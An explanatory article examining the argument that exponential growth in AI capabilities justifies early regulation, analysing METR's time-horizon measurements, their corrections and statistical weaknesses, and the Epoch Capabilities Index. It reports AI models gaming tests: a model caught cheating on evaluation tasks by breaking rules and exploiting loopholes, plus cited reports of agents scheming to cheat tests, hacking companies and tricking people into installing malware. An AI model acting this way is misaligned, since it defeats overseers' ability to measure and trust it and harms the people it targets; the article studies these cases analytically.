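# Claims of exponential growth in AI capabilities and their use in arguments for regulation

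## The claim and the steps it depends on

Many people who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) argue that it has been improving exponentially, so a dangerous new ability is close and rules must be in place before it arrives. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a short version of this argument in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that "AI's exponential progress has created an urgency and a pace of change" that lawmaking cannot normally keep up with. He wants a law that requires independent testing of the most capable models and lets the government block any that pose unacceptable risks. Amodei has an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic builds such models and would have to follow the rules.

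In speeches and opinion pieces the argument usually takes up a sentence or two. Written out, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The capabilities of AI systems, as researchers have measured them, have grown exponentially.
2. They will go on growing that way.
3. Continued growth will bring a particular new ability by about a particular date, perhaps suddenly.
4. That ability will work outside tests, and it can do serious harm.
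5. Rules that governments make after the ability arrives will come too late.

So governments should make the rules now.

Amodei's essay contains all of these steps. As evidence of past growth, he cites models' progress in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. He also relies on scaling laws, the relationships researchers have found between a model's performance and the computing power that goes into it. If those hold for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for AI that does most intellectual work far better than people do. As evidence of harm outside tests, he cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking skill, in his view, put finance, infrastructure and national security at risk, and he thinks biological dangers may come next. Regulation could come too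 late because Congress can take several years to pass a law, which by his forecast is long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to the country of geniuses.

The premise that regulation will come too late compares the speed of AI progress with the speed at which societies and their legislatures can respond. The economist Anton Korinek, quoted by the law firm CMS, says that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. The same growth in AI capabilities would be much less worrying to a legislature that could pass a good law in a month.

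### Which premises people accept

It is possible to accept some of the premises without accepting them all. For several years Amodei himself accepted that capabilities were growing exponentially and that danger was coming, but doubted that early rules would be better than later ones. By his account, Anthropic could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help someone produce biological weapons, but nobody knew what form the risk would take or how to test for it. He judged that a law written in advance could easily impose many pointless requirements while missing the worst dangers. He had seen this happen on a small scale with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, and he warns that when a company commits to a rigid list of requirements for future models, items that hardly matter may well take up 95% of the compliance work. During those years, Anthropic backed little more than laws requiring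 developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents.

He says he changed his mind because the risks had arrived. His 2026 case therefore rests partly on observation, and that part would hold even if there were considerable doubt about exponential growth in AI capabilities.

Some calls for regulation don't rely on exponential growth. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws argue for regulation by citing recent reports that AI agents had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. That argument could persuade even a reader who expected AI progress to stop tomorrow. So if one of the five premises is false, the argument from growth fails, but there may still be other grounds for regulation.

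People who agree that the matter is urgent also disagree about what to do. Andrea Miotti, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), wants a ban on AI that exceeds human intelligence. Republican senator Jim Banks also took seriously the possibility of AI that improves itself without human help, but he asked only that federal agencies account for it in voluntary testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). At an international AI summit in India in February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind conceded that regulators were struggling to keep up with AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI urged swift regulation, but the US delegation pushed back (Malay Mail, 2026).

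*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, gives the general reason. Two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still reach different decisions, because their decisions also depend on their values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the researchers checked it.

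The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power). A probability that low need not defeat the argument. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the contingencies of defence planners, who prepare for attacks they consider unlikely because being unprepared would be so harmful. But an advocate who reasons this way is relying on the size of the harm rather than on confidence in the trend.

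### The vocabulary of growth

A *capability* is what an AI system can do, as shown by its success on some set of tasks. Capabilities can't be measured directly, so researchers compare systems using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Sarma and colleagues note that the leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum and the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Growth claims are nearly always about the frontier, so the points on the curve represent different models, each the best at the time, rather than one system as it learns.

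*Exponential growth* multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period of time (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), while linear growth adds the same amount (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). The *doubling time* is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that starts at Q and has a doubling time of d reaches Q × 2^(t/d) after a time t. Exponential growth can be slow; savings that earn 2% a year, for example, take 35 years to double.

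Charts of AI progress often have a *logarithmic axis*, on which equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such an axis, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. On an ordinary axis, the same data stay near the bottom of the chart and then rise steeply, and the point where they seem to take off depends only on the range the axis covers.

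*Extrapolation* means extending a fitted trend beyond the dates for which there are data, and every claim that AI capabilities will keep growing as before involves it. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* defends the practice with an analogy, which it credits to the philosopher Will MacAskill, to the first weeks of COVID-19. News reports said at the time that only 300 people outside China had caught the virus and that it was too soon for alarm. People who looked at the doubling rate correctly expected millions of infections. The reports mistakenly inferred from the low number of cases that the number would stay low, and anyone who dismisses AI because of what it cannot yet do may be making the same mistake.

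The analogy has limits. The post's author grants that AI progress might plateau and that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for the virus. Epidemics also run out of people to infect, so their curves start out almost exponential and then flatten into an S shape. Someone who looks only at the early part may not be able to tell whether a curve is exponential or S-shaped.

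### Fast, exponential, accelerating, sudden

People who call for regulation often conflate four claims about AI progress that need different evidence. Amodei's essay uses "lightning pace", "exponential" and "suddenly" within a few pages of one another.

Progress is fast if much changes in a short time, whether or not the growth is exponential. UN Secretary-General António Guterres described AI as "advancing at runaway speed" when he opened an international conference on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026 (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He supported this by observing that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. These figures count users, and a product can spread to a billion people without becoming more capable.

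The claim that progress is *exponential* describes the shape of a curve, and it has a definite meaning only for a particular quantity, measured in some unit at several dates. People sometimes cite quantities that are not capabilities. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* lists the length of the tasks that AI can do alongside the number of AI models that companies can run (up 25-fold a year, by its figures) and the computing power available (up more than threefold). The last two are inputs, and capability may not grow in step with them. Amodei's sentence about scaling laws similarly describes growth with computing power. It implies a rate of growth over time only if one also assumes how quickly computing power will increase.

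*Accelerating* has a weak sense and a strong one. Any exponential accelerates in the weak sense, because each doubling adds more than the last. Going from one hour to two adds one hour, while going from eight to sixteen adds eight. In the strong sense, the doubling time itself shrinks, and the line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards. Guterres could have meant either when he told the UN's scientific panel on AI in March 2026 that "we are indeed in a high level of acceleration", as reported in Digital Watch's *UN warns of urgency in shaping responsible AI governance*. Alan Finkel clearly means the strong one in *Can Trump and Xi cooperate to guide humanity through the AI revolution?*, an opinion piece of September 2026. He writes that "generative AI capability" doubled every seven months from 2020 to 2024 and has doubled every four months since. He adds that the rate is probably faster still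 with the newest models, which is a guess. He takes the other two figures from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, but METR measures the length of the tasks that models complete, which is narrower than capability in general. Finkel also compares these doublings with those of computer chips, every two years since 1965, as if a doubling of one thing were comparable with a doubling of the other.

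If the doubling time is shrinking, growth is faster than exponential, and a forecaster has to decide which rate to use and whether it will keep changing.

A *sudden* ability is one that is absent or nearly absent shortly before it is fully present. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made a claim of this kind. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* recounts that he warned of systems that could "revolutionize any field overnight" and said the danger could rise dramatically as soon as 2027 or 2028, once AI systems can do AI research and each generation builds a stronger one.

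The claim that AI capabilities grow exponentially is in tension with the claim that they arrive suddenly. If a capability doubles on a steady schedule, people can predict when it will reach a threshold, but they can't use the trend to predict a jump that departs from it. Either claim can support early rules, the first because we know when the threshold is coming and the second because we can't know and should be ready, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. People may confuse the two partly because steady growth can look sudden. If a capability doubles every four months, a system goes from an eighth of the required level to the full level within a year, and someone who checks only whether it can do the job will see no change until it can.

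### What the doubling time does to the date

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Estimates of its doubling time include seven months, four months and 89 days. Suppose that a system handles one-hour tasks today and that growth is perfectly exponential.

| Doubling time | Task length after one year | After two years | Time until it handles 40-hour tasks |
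|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 11 hours | 37 months |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 21 months |
| 89 days | 17 hours | 295 hours | 16 months |

The highest figure is about five times the lowest after one year and 27 times the lowest after two, and the gap keeps widening. For example, *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* cites a doubling every seven months, rounds this to "twice a year", and concludes that task length will grow by a factor of a million in a decade. Two doublings a year do give a factor of a million, but a doubling every seven months gives about 145,000, and a doubling every four months gives about a billion.

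An error in the starting point affects the dates much less. If the system actually handles two-hour tasks today, every date in the last column moves forward by only one doubling time.

The predicted date also depends on the ability in question. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines. Anyone who says "human-level AI" is a certain number of years away has to say which of these they mean.

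The doubling time can decide whether the premise that a law would come too late holds. Suppose the dangerous ability is to carry out a 40-hour week's work unaided, and a law takes two years to pass and come into force. If the doubling time is seven months, a legislature that starts today finishes about a year early, and could wait a while to learn more. At four months, it finishes nearly three months late. At 89 days, it finishes more than eight months late, and only a faster procedure or a law prepared in advance would have helped.

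## How the time-horizon curve is measured

METR's chart of models' time horizons against their release dates is probably the best-known evidence for the premise that measured AI capabilities have grown exponentially. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The paper also notes that the chart shows a statistical estimate rather than a physical quantity, so its reliability depends on how METR calculates each point.

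### Tasks and human times

Kwa, West and colleagues devised the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because ordinary benchmarks can't compare models with very different abilities. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would have failed every question on a test that challenges a 2025 model. Measuring tasks by how long they take people gave the researchers a single scale for both models.

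The original suite has 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is identifying which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). Longer ones include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes), and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30 (8 hours). Software scores all of the tasks. In January 2026, METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks (METR 2026). METR added 73 tasks, revised 53 and dropped 15, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could get the points without doing the work.

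To find a task's human time, METR times skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they attempt it for pay. For the original paper, they made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR uses only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours rather than two and a half. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Where METR has no valid timing, for example because too few people finished, it uses an expert's estimate. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it does this for 29% of the 228 tasks.

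The time a task takes a human also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI models succeeded as often as one would expect from the contractors' times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its measurements, explains that a two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

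### From successes to a horizon

METR gives each AI model software that lets it run commands and use tools, then has it attempt every task several times (about eight in the original paper). Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, an attempt succeeds if it reaches a threshold based on human performance.

Longer tasks are usually harder for the models, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

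log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 0 when the chance of success is 50% and about 1.39 when it is 80%. The term log₂(human time) goes up by one whenever human time doubles, so the log-odds fall by b with each doubling. For each model, METR chooses the a and b that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one kind of problem does not dominate the result.

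Suppose a model has a = 4.8 and b = 0.6, with human time in minutes. Its chance of success is 50% when 4.8 − 0.6 × log₂(human time) = 0. At that point log₂(human time) is 8, so the 50% horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. At the 80% horizon the left side equals 1.39, which gives about 52 minutes. The same curve implies that the model succeeds on 97% of four-minute tasks, 78% of one-hour tasks and 24% of 16-hour tasks.

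The curve also implies a 99% horizon of little more than a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI system can work on its own. METR finds that models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can still have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

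Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes the size of this gap. If a model were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its success rate would have a half-life, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, which means that success declines more gradually with task length than a half-life would imply. One likely reason is that tasks that take humans the same time differ greatly in how hard they are for AI.

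To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. It estimates the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, allowing repeats, and redoing the whole calculation. It does this 10,000 times, and the 95% interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

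### Results before March 2026

In the original paper, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with an uncertainty interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon was much shorter but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

The January 2026 release allows a comparison between the old and new tasks. The horizons below are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. The Claude models are Anthropic's and the others are OpenAI's.

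| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Because GPT-4's horizon fell and GPT-5's rose, the line became steeper:

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
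|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the 196 days in the last column combine old measurements with new ones. It gave no intervals for the period since 2024. Kwa and colleagues had already said they had little confidence in a trend fitted only to 2024 and 2025, because it rested on seven frontier models. The shortest doubling time, which makes the case for early rules look most pressing, is therefore based on the least data.

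Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the line than in any one horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope hardly changes. That argument works only if the tasks are equally unrepresentative for old and new models, and the January revision shows that they may not be. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflected a slightly different trend. The slope changed much more when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. They got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. Annotators had estimated how long the SWE-bench problems take humans, and their estimates were too short for the easiest ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this explains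 part of the difference.

### The correction and the results since

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had affected all of these figures. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks in the suite, and a curve that falls too gently from those high success rates reaches 50% at too long a task length. In a review of its statistical assumptions later that month, METR explained that the correction had shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

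This has little effect on the trend. If the correction took the full 20% off the newest model's time horizon and nothing off the oldest's, a doubling time of 89 days over roughly two years would become about 93 days.

The leading model at the time of the review was Claude Opus 4.6, with a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon works out to about 70 minutes, a tenth as long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and a model released soon afterwards had already reached half that. She took this as a sign that her forecast had been too cautious, although she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

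METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and declined to endorse any single measurement. In November it updated the chart with a new set of tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

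### Why the newest values are weak

Time Horizon 1.1 contains only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than a horizon of a few minutes. But a model that can do most of the suite has very few tasks beyond the point where it starts to fail, so its estimated horizon depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

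METR's March review reports that Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed the data to count these failures as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The failures had lengthened the horizon because, on a logistic curve, the probability of failure on very easy tasks is extremely low. Even a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

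METR also tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Some used curves of a different shape, and one averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. Most gave recent models 50% horizons that were up to 35% shorter and 80% horizons that were up to 100% longer. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks METR had left out of the fit, but METR did not use that version for its published figures.

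A handful of tasks can also change a model's measured horizon substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, so developers could have trained their models on those tasks. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of four long machine-learning tasks on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR ran simple checks, found no sign that the model had memorised the four, and thinks that Opus 4.6 is probably good at that kind of work.

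The human times are noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than their labels, because extreme values in noisy data are often extreme partly by chance. This would exaggerate the horizons of the strongest models. In one attempt to correct for the noise, METR got a horizon of 7 hours and 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, or 5 hours and 20 minutes with private tasks only. It warns against relying on either number, because the technique itself relies on extrapolation and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

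These errors are large as percentages, but exponential growth would make up for them quickly. Going from 5 hours and 20 minutes to 12 hours takes a little more than one doubling, or about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. If the lowest of these estimates is right, a forecast based on the published horizon would be about five months early. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 15 months at that rate.

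METR (2026) had a different problem measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally scores cheating, which means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it, as failure. Scored that way, Sol's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours, a little below that of Opus 4.6. Counting the cheating as success gave a horizon of more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval that R&D World gives as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. OpenAI, which had given METR early access to the model, reviewed and approved METR's post before publication.

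Someone who wants to know whether Sol does the work it is given should count cheating as failure. But a model that gets round the rules of a test may well have been able to do the task honestly, and it gets no credit for that ability under the strict rule. The choice of scoring rule also changes how Sol compares with forecasts. Kwa and colleagues picked 167 hours, a month of full-time work, as a milestone at which AI might transform society or be capable of causing a catastrophe, and their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029. Sol had passed that mark by June 2026 under the most generous scoring, but under METR's usual scoring it was almost four doublings short, which is about 16 months at a doubling time of four months and 27 months at seven.

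The longer tasks METR added in November should help measure models for which the earlier tasks were too easy. But human completion times are still noisy, because paying several experts to work on the same task for weeks is expensive and the lengths of the new tasks are estimates.

### Equal multiples and unequal progress

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a reader would assume that going from 3 minutes to 30 takes as much progress as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

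METR's logistic curve is based on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the record of which models had succeeded on it, and used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Over most of the range, difficulty rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling, but it barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Models therefore needed much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

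To test their curves, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the results on the omitted families. Their estimates did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The reanalysis therefore casts doubt on the middle of METR's chart, but the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, which are the chart's most recent points.

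Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score, not expressed in minutes, based on its results across all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's line is therefore a good record of how ability has grown, even though its values in minutes are unreliable in the flat region.

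Difficulty may have other flat or steep regions among tasks longer than a day, for which there have been almost no data. If a two-week task is hardly more difficult than a two-day task, a model's horizon could grow from two days to two weeks very quickly with little gain in ability. If it is much more difficult, the horizon could stall while ability continues to grow. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking for this whenever someone adds longer tasks to the suite, as METR did the following month.

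### Whether the method guarantees a straight line

METR fits success rates against the logarithm of human time. A reader might suspect that this makes exponential growth almost automatic, with any steady improvement appearing as a straight line on the chart.

The formula makes this easy to test. The 50% horizon is 2 to the power of a/b. Suppose that b stays at 0.6 and that a new model comes out each year for four years, and consider three imaginary histories:

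| Yearly gains in a | Values of a | 50% horizons in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.0, 3.6, 4.2, 4.8 | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Shrinking | 3.0, 4.2, 4.6, 4.8 | 32, 128, 203, 256 |
| Growing | 3.0, 3.2, 3.8, 4.8 | 32, 40, 81, 256 |

METR's method could produce any of these, and only the equal gains give exponential growth. Nothing in the fit makes the gains equal. METR fits each model separately and uses the release dates only afterwards, when it draws the chart. Nguyen and Fithian stress this point and call the exponential growth "entirely empirical". METR has also compared an exponential trend with a linear one and with a hyperbolic one, which speeds up faster than any exponential, for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. (An S-curve is harder to rule out.)

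The choice of a logistic curve can't explain the size of the increase either. The horizon grew roughly 200-fold between the first version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice of curve, reasonable alternatives give horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5.

If ability rises by equal amounts each year and each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, horizons must grow exponentially. METR assumes the second condition when it fits the curve, and that assumption could have been badly wrong. If difficulty rose in proportion to human time itself, so that the ninth hour of a task added as much difficulty as the first, equal yearly gains in ability would add the same number of minutes to the horizon each year. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis shows that METR's assumption is roughly correct for these tasks, apart from the flat region. Their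 ability scores, which come from the same test results as METR's exponential, rise in a nearly straight line on an ordinary axis.

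## What it means for a capability to grow exponentially

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is another measure of AI progress that rises linearly. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, finds that the frontier score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The table compares the index with METR's January 2026 horizons for five models.

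| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 4.1 | 142 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 5.1 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 5.9 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 6.5 | 150 |

Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 91-fold and the index grew by 19%. These figures describe largely the same gap between the models on different scales, since each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four points on the index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compares the two measures using the logarithm of the horizon, which also rises in a roughly straight line.

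So the same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another.

Percentage scores follow a different curve, because they can't exceed 100%. The software company Vellum reproduces OpenAI's figures for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%, Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Fable 5 scored 14.6 percentage points higher than Opus 5, while Astra scored only 9.8 points higher than Fable 5. But Astra's improvement is the larger one when measured by failure rate, because Fable 5 failed about half as often as Opus 5, and Astra failed about a fifth as often as Fable 5.

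A little algebra shows how steady progress can produce all of these shapes. In METR's formula, the 50% horizon equals 2^(a/b). Suppose that the slope b stays fixed and that the model's ability a starts at a₀ and rises by g a year. After t years,

horizon = 2^((a₀ + gt)/b) = 2^(a₀/b) × 2^(gt/b)

This is exponential growth with a doubling time of b/g years. With b = 0.6 and g = 1.8, the horizon doubles every four months. Here is an imaginary series of models that improves at that rate:

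| Year | Ability (a) | 50% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 8 minutes | 15% |
| 1 | 3.6 | 64 minutes | 51% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 8.5 hours | 86% |
| 3 | 7.2 | 68 hours | 97% |

Ability rose as much in the third year as in each of the other two years, but someone who looked only at the last column might conclude that progress had nearly stopped by then.

### How the index works

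Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI. Because benchmarks saturate so quickly, few of them cover both old and new models. The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one formula to all of them:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%.

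A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the actual scores. The fit can compare two models scored on different tests, as long as other models' scores connect those tests. It doesn't use release dates, so the formula doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time. Ho and colleagues nevertheless found that capability at the frontier rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

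The formula uses only the difference between C and D. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double every C and D and halve every α. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is 1.66 times as much. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-4 at 126 and makes GPT-5's score only 1.19 times as high.

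The zero and unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary, so "twice as capable" has no meaning on it, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C (in Fahrenheit, they are 68 and 50). Comparisons between gaps still hold when the zero or unit changes. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini is roughly halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 whichever zero and unit are used. Epoch AI can also meaningfully compare the gain of 14 points a year since September 2024 with the 6 points a year it finds for models that don't reason step by step before answering.

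Even the gaps depend on an assumption, though. Ho and colleagues chose the S-shaped curve because it was simple and roughly matched how benchmark scores behave. One can rewrite their formula with X = e^C and Y = e^D:

score = X^α / (X^α + Y^α)

Measuring capability as X = e^C instead of C predicts exactly the same scores, but X grows exponentially. A rise of 0.55 units a year in C multiplies X by 1.73 each year, so X doubles every 15 months. No benchmark result could show which of the two is the true capability. X does at least have a natural zero, and doubling it doubles the odds of a right answer on WinoGrande.

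Ho and colleagues also converted their scores into time horizons, using models that METR had tested:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit is good but not perfect (R² = 0.85). It implies that the horizon doubles about every four months when C rises by 0.55 a year. The same linear rise in C can therefore be expressed as exponential growth with a doubling time of 15 months or four months, depending on which quantity C is converted into.

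A single number also hides differences between skills. Claude models do better than their overall capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The number also depends on which tests are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit, and Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

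### "5000 times more capable"

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues warn that society and policymakers risk underestimating AI because people tend to expect linear change. They extrapolate past growth to predict that by 2030 AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable" than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

The numbers come from their chart, which uses METR's data to plot the difficulty of the tasks that models complete with 80% probability. The fitted curve doubles about every seven months. At that rate, growth by a factor of 5,000 takes 12.3 doublings, or 86 months, which is the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2030. Growth by a factor of 200 takes 7.6 doublings, or about 53 months, which is the time from GPT-5's release to the beginning of 2030.

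The 5,000-fold growth is therefore in the length of the tasks. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) puts GPT-5's 80% horizon at 26 minutes, and 200 times that is 87 hours. The prediction is that in 2030 the best models will succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two working weeks. That would be a very important development, and readers can compare it with work they know. If the unit is left out, a reader might think that AI will be 5,000 times as fast, as useful or as dangerous.

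The predicted 5,000-fold increase in the horizon, or 12.3 doublings, looks much smaller on other scales. On the conversion by Ho and colleagues, it equals 2.3 units of C, or roughly 50 points on the ECI. The imagined model would therefore score about 176 on the ECI, which is 1.4 times GPT-4's 126. The odds of a right answer on WinoGrande would grow about tenfold.

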